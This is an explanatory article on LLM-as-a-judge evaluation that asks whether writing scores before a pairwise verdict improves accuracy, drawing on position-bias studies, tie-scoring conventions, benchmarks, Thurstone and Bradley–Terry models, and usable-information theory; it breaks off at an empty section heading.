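# Do intermediate scores improve an LLM judge's pairwise verdict? Scores as noisy observations of hidden quality

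## LLM judges and the forms their output can take

An LLM judge is a large language model that evaluates answers written by other models or by people. It is given a question, one or two answers and an instruction to assess them, and it replies in text, usually with some reasoning and then a score or a choice. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) called the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" and proposed it as a substitute for human evaluation, which is slow and costly. On comparisons where neither side declared a tie, the paper's GPT-4 judge agreed with human experts 85 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent agreement among the experts themselves.

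Developers use LLM judges to rank finished models, to pick the best of several candidate answers to a user's question, and to supply rewards during training (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024, *JudgeBench*). The usual training method, as *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) explains, is to train a reward model on human choices until it can predict which of two texts people would prefer, and then to adjust the assistant so that its answers earn higher predicted reward. An LLM judge can take the reward model's place. Mistakes do the most harm in training, because a judge that regularly prefers long answers to correct ones trains the assistant to write long answers.

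An LLM judge comparing two answers can name the better one directly or write a score for each before choosing. It is not obvious that the scores improve the choice.

### Four output formats

An LLM judge might compare two answers to the question "How many days did February 1900 have?" Answer A is "28, because a century year is a leap year only if 400 divides it," and Answer B is "29, because 4 divides 1900." Answer A is right, and the judge could report this in four ways.

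| Format | Output | What the judge writes after its reasoning | How the winner emerges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict-only | (t, y) | A is better | from the verdict |
| Scores-only | (t, s_a, s_b) | A: 9.5, B: 2.0 | the higher score wins |
| Scores-then-verdict | (t, s_a, s_b, y) | A: 9.5, B: 2.0, A is better | from the verdict |
| Pointwise | (t, s) | 9.0 in a run that shows only A; 3.5 in a run that shows only B | the higher score wins |

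The notation comes from *J1*, in which Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained judges at Meta in all four formats. The question is x, the two answers are a and b, and t is the chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes first. The judge's scores for the two answers are s_a and s_b, s is the score of an answer judged alone, and y is the verdict. The J1 prompts ask for scores from 0 to 10 with at most one decimal place. In the scores-then-verdict format, only y counts as the judge's decision, and Whitehouse and colleagues interpret the scores as observations of each answer's latent (unobserved) quality. The format doesn't require the verdict to favor the answer with the higher score.

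A pointwise judge needs only one run per answer, whereas the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of competitors, as Zheng and colleagues point out. Ten models make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. But a pointwise judge scores each answer separately, so it may miss a small difference between two answers.

The order in which a judge writes things matters because of how language models produce text. They write one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (2025) gives the standard formal statement: at each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, conditional on the prompt and on everything it has written so far. For a judge in the scores-then-verdict format, the probability of the whole output therefore splits into four factors:

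P(t, s_a, s_b, y | x, a, b) = P(t | x, a, b) · P(s_a | x, a, b, t) · P(s_b | x, a, b, t, s_a) · P(y | x, a, b, t, s_a, s_b)

The last factor is the important one. In the verdict-only format, the verdict depends on the question, the answers and the reasoning, but here it can also depend on the two written scores. The second score can likewise depend on the first. The verdict comes last, so it cannot affect either score.

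A model can condition on its earlier text without making much use of it, but there is evidence that the order of the output has large effects. In *LLM as a Scorer* (2024), a version of GPT-4 rated 25 sets of dialogues. With one output layout, its mean score was 5.34 when it wrote its reasons before the score and 3.26 when it wrote the score first, although the reasons were similar. The experiment measured the level of the scores and does not show which order makes them more accurate. The evidence is clearer for reasoning problems, where *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) reports that left-to-right models lose a good deal of accuracy when the prompt makes them answer before reasoning.

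### Position bias

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. To measure it, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each opening question in their test set twice, which produced pairs of very similar answers, and showed each pair to a judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 65.0 percent of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2 percent and Claude-v1 on 23.8 percent. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured the answer shown first. The test was severe, since even people could not always tell the answers apart.

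Later judges also show position bias, but to very different degrees. On 1,120 pairs, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that reversing the order produced inconsistent judgments 76.2 percent of the time with Llama 3 8B and 25.3 percent of the time with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four judges on 1,200 pairs without allowing ties. Reversing the order changed between 24 percent (GPT-OSS-120b) and 53 percent (DeepSeek-V3.1) of a judge's verdicts.

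Some studies instead report a net preference, which is how far the first position's share of wins departs from one half. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found values from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, with GPT-5.4 above 0.05. A small net preference can hide many verdicts that change when the answers are swapped, because changes that favour the first position cancel those that favour the second. In *BayesJudge* (2026), for example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no net bias, yet it chose the second position in both orders on 68 pairs and the first position in both orders on 38. Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, chose the second position in both orders on 794 pairs and the first on only one.

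Reasoning makes a judge's verdicts somewhat more consistent when the order of the answers changes. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) found that a chain of thought raised this consistency from 83.4 to 91.3 percent for a small model, Qwen 3 4B. A pointwise judge avoids the problem because it sees only one answer at a time, but its scores may still be affected by the layout of its instructions. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the order of entries in a scoring rubric changed which answer scored highest in 21 to 38 percent of cases, even for the least biased judge.

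### Accuracy, flips and ties

To measure a judge's accuracy, researchers take pairs in which they already know the better answer and count how often the judge picks it. Because of position bias, they also need to report the order in which they showed the answers. Some studies show each pair once, in a random order. Others show it in both orders and report position-consistent accuracy, the share of pairs that the judge gets right both times. A verdict flip is a pair on which the judge changes its preferred answer when the order is swapped.

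Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs in both orders. It picks the better answer both times on 60 pairs and the worse answer both times on 15. On the remaining 25 the verdict flips, and the judge is right only in the first order on 15 of them and only in the second on 10. Its accuracy is 75 percent in the first order and 70 percent in the second, its flip rate is 25 percent, and its position-consistent accuracy is 60 percent. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) observes that exactly one of the two verdicts on a flipped pair is correct. Without ties, the average accuracy therefore equals the position-consistent accuracy plus half the flip rate, which here is 60 + 12.5 = 72.5 percent.

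Position bias can sharply lower position-consistent accuracy without changing ordinary accuracy. A judge that always chooses the first answer averages 50 percent on ordinary accuracy and 0 percent on position-consistent accuracy. A judge that tosses a coin independently for each verdict would average 50 and 25 percent. A score of 60 percent on one measure is therefore not equivalent to 60 percent on the other.

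Ties also complicate comparisons between scores and verdicts. A judge that writes scores can give both answers an 8, while a verdict-only judge whose prompt offers just "A" or "B" must choose one. If, on 100 pairs, the scoring judge gives the better answer the higher score 65 times, the worse answer the higher score 20 times, and equal scores 15 times, its accuracy depends on how ties are counted. It is 65 percent if a tie counts as 0, and 72.5 percent if a tie counts as 0.5, the average result of a coin toss. A verdict-only judge that chooses correctly on 70 of the pairs is therefore more accurate than the scoring judge under the first rule and less accurate under the second.

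Papers differ in how they score ties. The accuracy formula in *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) credits a pair only when the better answer has the strictly higher score. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) gives half a point for a tie. In that paper, with pointwise whole-number scores from 1 to 9 and no chain of thought, GPT-4o tied on 17 percent of the pairs from one benchmark and Llama 3.1 8B on 35 percent. Giving those ties half credit instead of none adds 8.5 percentage points to GPT-4o's accuracy and 17.5 to Llama's. For judges that may declare a tie, Tan and colleagues show each pair in both orders. They accept a correct verdict in one order with a tie in the other, but count two ties or two opposite verdicts as an error.

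### The benchmarks and their labels

A judge's accuracy also depends on who or what decided which answer was better. Six test sets recur in research on scores and verdicts, and they differ in how the better answer was chosen.

MT-Bench has 80 two-part questions with answers from six models. Its labels are about 3,000 votes, mostly by graduate students, whom Zheng and colleagues treated as experts. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which has two parts. One contains 16,038 votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models. The other uses automatic checks to separate right from wrong answers to problems in mathematics, science, coding and other fields. JudgeBench contains 350 pairs of GPT-4o answers to hard questions. Each pair has one correct answer and one subtly wrong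 answer, labeled using the known solutions.

RewardBench has 2,985 pairs on chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. Lambert and colleagues drew them largely from earlier datasets and chose pairs in which one answer is better for a verifiable reason, such as a bug in the other's code. RM-Bench pairs correct answers with subtly faulty ones, with each answer written in three styles, from terse to elaborately formatted. Its labels come from human checks for chat, unit tests for code and known solutions for mathematics. For safety prompts, the labels depend on whether the model should have refused. *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (Saha, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents FollowBenchEval, which has 205 pairs in which one answer meets every constraint in the instruction, such as a word limit, and the other does not.

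An LLM judge can't realistically match every label when the labels are votes, because voters disagree with each other. Wang and colleagues therefore keep only the 1,132 of 1,814 MT-Bench comparisons on which the human judges were unanimous. Labels from automatic checks are more reliable, but they cover only questions with a checkable answer.

RewardBench is also dated. Frick and colleagues found in 2024 that, among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse results when used for training. Models score about 20 points lower on average on its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), and those scores closely track results after training. A difference of a point or so on the original RewardBench is therefore weak evidence that one judge is better than another.

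### Reinforcement learning on verdicts

Researchers can also train a judge on pairs with known labels. The model reads a pair and writes several judgments of it, which differ because it samples its words at random. Whitehouse and colleagues used five. Each judgment gets a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 if it does not. The training algorithm then compares each reward with the group's average. If three of the five verdicts are right, the average is 0.6, so the rewards for the correct judgments are 0.4 above average and those for the wrong ones are 0.6 below. The algorithm changes the model's parameters to make the correct judgments more likely and the wrong ones less likely, and repeats the process over thousands of pairs. If all five verdicts are right, or all five are wrong, the rewards are equal and the algorithm has no difference to learn from. The reward depends only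 on the verdict, not on the chain of thought or any scores the judge writes before it. Training makes such reasoning and scores more common if they tend to lead to correct verdicts.

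## A score as a noisy observation of hidden quality

In one sentence, Whitehouse and colleagues describe the scores in the scores-then-verdict format as "observations of unknown latent variables" that help with the pairwise judgment. They do not name the variables there, but they most likely mean the quality of each answer, since the prompt asks for higher scores for better answers. A reader would have to infer that quality from the scores, as a teacher infers a pupil's ability from test marks.

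In statistics, describing a score as a noisy observation of hidden quality usually introduces a model with two parts. A likelihood gives the probability of each possible score for an answer of a given quality, and an inference step estimates the quality from the scores. Suppose a judge's scores equal the true qualities plus independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, and nothing else is known about the answers. If Answer A scores one point higher than Answer B, the probability that A is better is 76 percent.

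The latent variables are an interpretation of the format. Whitehouse and colleagues do not specify a likelihood or perform any such inference. Their prompt does not explain how the verdict should follow from the scores, and the model generates the verdict as it does any other text. In contrast, *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) fits a model with an explicit latent score to judges' ratings.

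Training doesn't guarantee that a judge's scores are noisy observations of hidden quality. The reward depends only on the verdict, so a judge that wrote 5 and 5 for every pair would earn full reward as long as its verdicts were right. Whether the scores measure anything has to be tested, and the relevant evidence depends on what "noisy observation of hidden quality" means.

### Three readings of the sentence

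**The score measures the answer's real quality.** On this reading, a score is evidence of an answer's quality, as a thermometer reading is evidence of a room's temperature. It would count against this reading if scores failed to rise with quality in cases where people know the quality on other grounds, or if scores changed when something irrelevant to quality changed. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Kumar, 2026) proposes a test of the second kind, which changes cues irrelevant to quality while keeping the judged texts fixed. The paper describes judges whose verdicts and explanations follow such cues instead of the texts.

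*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) estimates the latent quality of 1,600 summaries twice, once from LLM judges' ratings and once from human ratings. Each set of ratings distinguished the summaries with good precision, yet the two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.37, so random error in the scores can't explain most of the disagreement. The LLM judges' ratings reflect something stable that overlaps only partly with what people mean by a good summary.

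The name of a latent variable can hide this problem. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, call theirs "genuine quality", although they estimate it from one judge's ratings under four slightly different wordings of a prompt. A stable bias in the judge could equally explain what those ratings have in common. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, more carefully describe the latent variable in their model of a panel of judges as the panel's consensus, and warn that the whole panel can agree for the same wrong reason.

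**The score reports an assessment that the model has already formed.** On this reading, the score is evidence about the judge rather than the answer. A mismatch between the scores and the model's internal state would refute this reading, but inaccurate scores would not, because a model that judges answers badly could still report its assessments faithfully. Researchers could test for a mismatch by predicting the preferred answer from the model's activations (the numbers inside the network as it processes text) just before it writes the scores. If the prediction matched the later verdict but the scores often favored the other answer, the scores would be poor reports of the model's assessment.

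Scores that varied widely from run to run, even after identical reasoning, would also suggest that the judge had no settled assessment to report. But *TrustJudge* (2025) offers a version of this reading that allows for such variation. It treats the judge's internal assessment as a probability distribution over the possible scores, so a judge that writes 6 half the time and 8 half the time has a wide distribution. This version is harder to refute because it fits any amount of variation, but it still implies that the distribution should depend on the answer and not on arbitrary features of the scale.

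**The score is a step on the way to the verdict.** A judge could write many different pairs of scores for the same two answers, and each pair makes some verdicts more likely than others. Adding up the possibilities gives the overall probability of a verdict:

p(y | x, a, b) = Σ_s p(s | x, a, b) · p(y | s, x, a, b)

Here s is a pair of scores, and the formula omits the chain of thought for brevity. Suppose the judge writes 8 and 6 with probability 0.60, 7 and 7 with probability 0.25, and 6 and 8 with probability 0.15. If it then chooses A with probability 0.95 after the first pair, 0.50 after the second and 0.05 after the third, its overall probability of choosing A is 0.57 + 0.125 + 0.0075, or about 70 percent.

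A single run draws one pair of scores and continues from there instead of computing this sum, so a run that produces 6 and 8 will almost always end with a verdict for B. Running the judge many times and counting the verdicts approximates the sum. Maia Polo and colleagues use this kind of sampling to estimate how likely a judge is to give each rating across all the chains of thought it might write.

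The equation follows from the rules of probability, so no observation could refute it, even if the scores are nonsense. The claim that the scores affect the verdict could be false, however. To test it, a researcher could replace a written 8 and 6 with 6 and 8, leave the preceding text unchanged, and let the model continue. If the probability of each verdict stayed the same, the scores would not be affecting the decision.

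The equation also doesn't imply that writing scores makes a judge more accurate. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) distinguishes the probability of an answer summed over everything a model might think first from its probability when the model answers without thinking. Similarly, a judge that writes scores and one that gives only a verdict can have different probabilities of choosing A, and the equation doesn't show which judge is right more often.

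A judge's scores might both report an internal assessment that reflects real quality and influence the verdict once written. But evidence for one of these readings may be only weak evidence for the other. If swapping the scores changes the verdict, they influence the decision, but they could still be poor measures of quality.

### The measurement model

The idea that scores measure quality can be written as a simple measurement model:

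s_i = q_i + b_i + e_i

The score s_i of answer i is the sum of its hidden quality q_i, a bias b_i and noise e_i. Bias is error, such as extra points for the answer shown first, that recurs whenever the judge scores the same answer under the same conditions. Noise varies from run to run and averages to zero.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) observed such noise in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* when they had seven LLM judges score the same answers twice with the same prompt, using a setting meant to remove randomness from word choice. The two scores matched exactly in 64 to 98 percent of cases, depending on the judge and the test set. The lowest figures came from a ten-point scale, where exact matches are less likely.

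A comparison depends only on the difference between two scores:

s_a − s_b = (q_a − q_b) + (b_a − b_b) + (e_a − e_b)

Any error that affects both scores equally cancels when the scores are compared. A judge that gives every answer two points too many still ranks them correctly, provided the inflated scores fit on the scale. Errors that affect only one answer, or push the two scores in opposite directions, do not cancel.

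### Thurstone's law and the Bradley–Terry model

This way of thinking about comparisons dates to 1927, when the psychologist Louis Thurstone wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of a specimen of handwriting. People can say which of two specimens is better, but they do not always give the same answer about the same pair. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, Thurstone assumed that each look at a specimen produces a value on an internal scale, and that this value fluctuates around a typical level. The observer chooses whichever specimen has the higher value at the time. Thurstone did not specify whether the process was psychical, neural, chemical or electrical, because his law did not depend on it.

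The law relates the true gap between two specimens to how often people prefer one of them:

S_1 − S_2 = x_12 · √(σ_1² + σ_2² − 2rσ_1σ_2)

S_1 and S_2 are the typical values of the two specimens, σ_1 and σ_2 are the standard deviations of their fluctuations, and r is the correlation between those fluctuations. The square root is the standard deviation of the difference. x_12 is the observed share of choices for the first specimen, converted into standard deviations of a normal curve. It is 0 if people choose the first specimen half the time and about 0.35 if they choose it 64 percent of the time.

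Thurstone could observe only the choices and had to infer the values. A judge in the scores-then-verdict format writes two scores, which might correspond to those values, and a verdict. In Thurstone's model, the option with the higher value is always chosen, but such a judge can choose the option it scored lower.

Thurstone also discussed why fluctuations might be correlated. An observer in a generous mood sees more merit than usual in both specimens, which makes the correlation positive. Contrast makes it negative, because an unusually fine specimen makes the one beside it look worse. Both effects could occur in an LLM judge. A chain of thought that begins with strict criteria would lower both scores. In the example about February 1900, a chain of thought that wrongly concluded that 1900 was a leap year would lower the correct answer's score and raise the wrong answer's score.

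In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model that gives each item a positive "worth", π. The probability that people prefer A to B is A's share of the total:

P(A preferred to B) = π_a / (π_a + π_b)

If A has a worth of 3 and B a worth of 1, people prefer A 75 percent of the time. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, describes the method as a way to run experiments when there is no natural measuring scale, as in tests of taste or smell. He credits the mathematician Ernst Zermelo with proposing the same model for chess in the 1920s.

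Taking logarithms shows the similarity to Thurstone's approach. If λ is the logarithm of an item's worth, the log-odds that people prefer A equal λ_a − λ_b, so the choice again depends on the difference between two positions on a scale. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*, explain that the formula also follows from Thurstone's account if the fluctuations have an extreme-value distribution instead of a normal one. The two models usually fit data almost equally well. If both give A a 64 percent chance of being preferred at some gap in quality, doubling the gap gives 76 percent in both, and doubling it again gives 92 percent in Thurstone's model and 91 in Bradley and Terry's.

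### A worked example

Suppose Answer A's true quality is 0.5 points higher than Answer B's, and each score has noise with a standard deviation of 1. The judge chooses the answer with the higher score. We can find how often it is right by dividing A's expected lead by the standard deviation of the difference between the two scores, then looking up the result on a cumulative normal curve.

| Case | Expected lead of the better answer | Standard deviation of the difference | Correct choices |
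|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | 0.5 | 1.41 | 64% |
| Noise correlated at 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 79% |
| Average of 16 independent scorings | 0.5 | 0.35 | 92% |
| Correlated noise, 0.3-point bonus for first position, better answer first | 0.8 | 0.63 | 90% |
| Correlated noise, same bonus, better answer second | 0.2 | 0.63 | 62% |

With independent noise, the variance of the difference is 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is 1.41. The lead of 0.5 is 0.35 standard deviations, so the judge is right 64 percent of the time.

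A correlation of 0.8 reduces the variance of the score difference to 1 + 1 − 1.6 = 0.4. Each score is as noisy as before, but most of the noise is now common to both. If a strict run lowers both scores by a point, 7.5 and 7.0 become 6.5 and 6.0, and A keeps its lead. Accuracy rises to 79 percent. Scoring two answers together may have this advantage, although the 0.8 is illustrative, not measured. If contrast between the answers made the correlation −0.5 instead, accuracy would fall to 61 percent.

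Averaging, by contrast, reduces the noise in each answer's score. The average of 16 independent scorings has a standard deviation of 0.25, a quarter of the original, and the better answer gets the higher average 92 percent of the time. This calculation assumes that the judge's errors are independent across runs. A mistake that the judge repeats in all 16 runs is bias, which averaging does not reduce.

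The last two rows add position bias to the correlated case. A bonus of 0.3 points for the first answer raises accuracy to 90 percent when the better answer comes first and lowers it to 62 percent when it comes second. The average over both orders is 76 percent, slightly below the unbiased judge's 79 percent. Bradley mentions a method from 1952 that allows for the order of presentation.

Even a judge with no position bias can change its verdict when the two answers swap places, because its noise differs between the two runs. If the noise is independent between the two orders, the biased judge changes its preferred answer on 40 percent of such pairs and the unbiased judge on 34 percent. A high flip rate can therefore come mostly from close pairs and noisy scores. An excess of flips in one direction is a better sign of position bias.

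### What the model assumes

The calculations assume that quality has one dimension, that the scale is stable, and that noise is unrelated to quality. Comparing a correct but rude answer with a polite but wrong one is a hard case for all three assumptions.

**One dimension of quality.** Suppose the rude answer deserves 9 for accuracy and 2 for courtesy, and the polite one deserves 2 for accuracy and 9 for courtesy. If accuracy makes up 70 percent of the total, the rude answer wins by 6.9 to 4.1. If accuracy makes up 40 percent, the polite answer wins by 6.2 to 4.8. Neither answer has a true overall quality until somebody decides how much courtesy matters. A benchmark that checks answers automatically in effect gives courtesy no weight, whereas people who vote on chatbot answers may give it some.

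If a judge has no fixed weighting, its errors in the two scores can reinforce each other instead of canceling. In this example, raising the weight on accuracy by ten percentage points adds 0.7 to the rude answer's score and takes 0.7 from the polite one's, so the gap changes by 1.4. Averaging many runs would reflect the judge's typical weighting, which may not be the one its users want. The judge might also use one weighting to score the answers and another to choose the winner. A contradiction between the scores and the verdict would then reflect different criteria rather than noise.

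The older models have the same limitation. The Bradley–Terry model implies that odds multiply, so if people prefer A to B by 2 to 1 and B to C by 3 to 1, they must prefer A to C by 6 to 1. The model cannot fit circular preferences. In Bradley's experience it usually fits well, and when it does not, one or more of the items often have a characteristic that the others lack. Rudeness could easily be such a characteristic.

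A single scale can also hide differences in taste. Bradley recounts an example from the 1952 paper in which two tasters compared pork from pigs raised on three diets. One taster preferred the first diet in 1 of its 10 comparisons, while the other taster preferred it in 7 of 10. Combining their choices gave the three diets 8, 12 and 10 wins, which suggests little difference in quality, but the totals are close only because the tasters disagreed.

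One remedy is to use several scales. *AGORA* (2026) gives each item a separate latent quality on every dimension and allows those qualities to be correlated. But separate scores may not fully separate the dimensions. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that when a judge applies several criteria in one run, its score on one may depend on which others are present. For example, a judge scoring accuracy and courtesy together might mark a rude answer down on both.

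The model also assumes a stable scale, on which a score of 8 means the same thing for every answer and in every run. Judges differ in how they use a scale. Choi and colleagues illustrate this with one judge that uses all five points and another that gives only 3, 4 or 5, so a 3 is a middling score from the first and the lowest score from the second. An unstable scale is a bigger problem for pointwise scores, since the standard can shift between runs, than when one judge scores two answers together and probably applies the same standard to both.

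Even a single judge's scale can depend on arbitrary details. Kim and colleagues reversed the numbers in the scoring instructions, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor, and then converted the results back. A judge that followed the descriptions would give the same assessments as before, apart from noise. But in 30 of 35 combinations of judge and test set, agreement between the original and reversed versions was more than two percentage points lower than agreement between two identical runs. On a set of summaries, Gemma-4-31B gave the same score 97.7 percent of the time when the instructions were repeated, but only 80.8 percent of the time when the numbers were reversed. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 86.2 and 81.9 percent.

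These results are evidence against the idea that scores simply measure quality or report an assessment formed independently of the numbers. They are weaker evidence about comparisons, because the judges scored every answer separately. If reversing the scale shifts both scores in a pair by the same amount, the better answer stays ahead.

**Noise unrelated to quality.** The worked example gives every score the same amount of noise. Thurstone knew this might be false, and in *Equally Often Noticed Differences* he considered specimens whose noise increases with their quality. Equal win rates then do not imply equal differences in quality. Suppose specimens A, B and C have true values of 0, 2 and 5, with standard deviations of 2, 3 and 4.5. People prefer B to A and C to B equally often, 71 percent of the time, although the first gap in quality is 2 and the second is 3.

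Scores from LLM judges could also be less noisy near the top of the scale. Whitehouse and colleagues report that one of their judges most often gave scores between 8 and 10. On a scale that ends at 10, error can lower an excellent answer's score by several points but can hardly raise it. The answer's average score will therefore be too low, and the measured gap between it and a merely good answer will be too small.

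Scoring fails most seriously when the judge's error consistently favors the worse answer. Suppose the correct but rude answer is better by 0.5 points, but the judge adds 0.6 to the score of any polite answer. If the noise in the two scores has a correlation of 0.8, the judge chooses the correct answer 44 percent of the time. Averaging 16 runs lowers that to 26 percent, because it reduces the noise that sometimes outweighed the bias.

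## Why writing scores first might improve a verdict, and why it might not

Whitehouse and colleagues do not explain why scores should help with the verdict. The case for them needs four premises:

1. Writing scores makes the judge do useful work that it would otherwise skip.
2. The scores keep what that work found.
3. The verdict uses the scores well.
4. Training on verdicts makes the scores informative.

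A judge that researchers prompt but do not train can do without the last premise, since its scores may be informative already.

### Whether scoring adds useful work

A judge produces its scores from material it already has. Let W be the answer that is really better, X the question and the two answers, and S the written scores. The judge computes S from X using fixed parameters and some random draws, and the draws have nothing to do with which answer is better. Anyone who has X therefore learns nothing more about W from S:

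I(W; X, S) = I(W; X) + I(W; S | X) = I(W; X) + 0

Here I is mutual information, the average amount of information, in bits, that one quantity provides about another. The result is a form of the data processing inequality, a theorem that no calculation on data can increase the information they contain about something else. A judge's own scores and chain of thought therefore cannot add information about W, though a second judge with different training, or a program that runs the code in an answer, could.

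Chains of thought nevertheless help models solve many problems, because the theorem takes no account of the effort needed to extract information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted messages in code. In principle the encrypted text reveals as much about an opponent's plans as the plain text would, but a reader who can't break the code learns nothing from it. Decryption therefore creates usable information. To measure this, Xu and colleagues limit the reader to a set V of possible prediction methods:

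I_V(X → W) = H_V(W) − H_V(W | X)

H_V is the lowest average surprise (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome) that any method in V can achieve, calculated first without X and then with X. Processing X can increase I_V, although it cannot increase mutual information.

Suppose a judge sees many pairs like the one about February 1900, with the right answer first half the time. If it has to choose at once, it may only be able to guess, in which case it gets 0 bits of usable information per pair. If it first writes out the division by 400, and can then pick the right answer with a justified confidence of 90 percent, it gets 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. The mutual information is 1 bit in both cases, because the text of the question and answers determines which answer is right. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about AlphaZero,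 which learned almost nothing by the classical measures, even though it learned to play games at a superhuman level from their rules, without human data.

So the data processing inequality does not rule out a gain from scores, but any gain must come from the judge doing more computation before it decides or considering the answers in a more useful way, such as one at a time.

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so every token it writes before the verdict adds computation. But a pair of scores takes only a few tokens, while the chains of thought of most pairwise judges in Whitehouse and colleagues' work settled at around 500 tokens. Their verdict-only and scores-then-verdict prompts both ask for evaluation criteria, a detailed comparison and, when helpful, a reference answer. The scores-then-verdict prompt also asks for scores.

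Considering each answer separately could help a judge that would otherwise base its verdict on one conspicuous difference, such as neater formatting. To score the answers, the judge has to make some overall assessment of each. A chain of thought can do this too, and the J1 prompts instruct the judge to explain how each answer meets its criteria. But a judge may not follow its prompt, and it is easier to notice that a score is missing than that the reasoning left something out.

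Separate assessment also has a drawback. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* found widespread disagreement between judges' pointwise scores and their pairwise choices, and suggests that the scores rely on a poorly calibrated internal scale, while a comparison gives the judge a concrete reference point. A judge in the scores-then-verdict format sees both answers when it scores them, so this problem should affect it less, but its two assessments are also less separate than they look.

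Scores can help most when the judge writes no reasoning. Wang and colleagues suggest that scoring both answers can itself serve as a reasoning step. Without a chain of thought, Mistral 7B picked the better answer on 65.5 percent of MT-Bench pairs when it chose directly and on 80.4 percent when it scored both. GPT-4o, a much stronger model, improved only from 85.9 to 86.8 percent, and on RewardBench it did worse with scores. Wang and colleagues counted the answer with the higher score as the winner, so the experiment shows that scoring can help a weak judge, but it doesn't test whether a verdict written after the scores would be as good.

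### What the scores keep

Even if scoring leads to more careful reasoning, the judge has to report the result as two short numbers. Suppose the judge's internal estimate of the gap between two answers varies from run to run, with a mean of 0.5 points in favor of the better answer and a standard deviation of 0.632. These are the figures for correlated noise in the measurement model. A verdict that follows the sign of this estimate is right 79 percent of the time. Now suppose the judge can express the gap only as a whole number of points, and a coin toss settles ties.

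| Internal estimate of the gap | Rounded gap | Share of runs | Correct choices, as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 1 or more | 50% | 50% |
| Between −0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 44% | 22% |
| Below −0.5 | −1 or less | 6% | 0% |

Accuracy falls to 72 percent. The entire loss comes from ties, because rounding never turns a lead for one answer into a lead for the other. When the rounded scores tie, the unrounded estimate favors the better answer 64 percent of the time, while a coin toss picks it only 50 percent of the time.

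Wang and colleagues found this kind of loss in real judges. When GPT-4o gave two answers the same score out of 9, the mean of its score distribution was still higher for the better answer 72 percent of the time. The figure for Llama 3.1 8B was 69 percent.

A finer scale can reduce the accuracy lost to rounding, but only if the judge uses the extra numbers. In the example, rounding to a tenth of a point would lower accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. But when Wang and colleagues extended the scale from 9 points to 99, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 20 percent of pairs, up from 17 percent. When they instead used the average of the score distribution, rounded to the nearest point, the longer scale reduced ties from 16 percent to 3 percent. Whitehouse and colleagues allowed one decimal place, but their pairwise judge's scores still clustered around a few values.

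Random error in writing the scores lowers accuracy further. If the judge adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each score, the standard deviation of the gap grows from 0.632 to 0.95. A verdict that favors the higher score is then right 70 percent of the time, even without rounding.

The judge can avoid these losses if it still uses the full context when it gives its verdict. After scoring both answers 7, it can look at them again and recover the small lead that rounding hid. If it recovers its original estimate every time, it gets 64 percent of the ties right and its overall accuracy returns to 79 percent, the same as the direct verdict's. To do better, the judge must learn something while scoring that it would not have worked out otherwise.

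A judge may not recover information that its intermediate judgments lost, even if it can still see the context. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rank lists of answers, either directly or after writing out a comparison of every pair. The direct rankings were more accurate, at 69.9 versus 62.4 percent on RM-Bench and 86.8 versus 83.7 percent on MT-Bench, although the model could see all the answers either way.

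Judges also lose information when they give a verdict without scores. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, trained small classifiers to predict human preferences from the activations of 50 judges. On a test set where the more polished answer is worse, the judges were right 45.6 percent of the time and the classifiers 84.6 percent. Much of that advantage came from superficial cues, since always picking the shorter answer gets 79.9 percent on this set. After Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the classifiers still reached 68.6 percent.

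A different form of output, such as scores, might therefore work better. But the classifiers learned from human labels which activations to rely on, and a judge writing a score has no such labels to guide it. On two tasks where judges scored single answers against a rubric, reading the activations gave no advantage.

### How the verdict uses the scores

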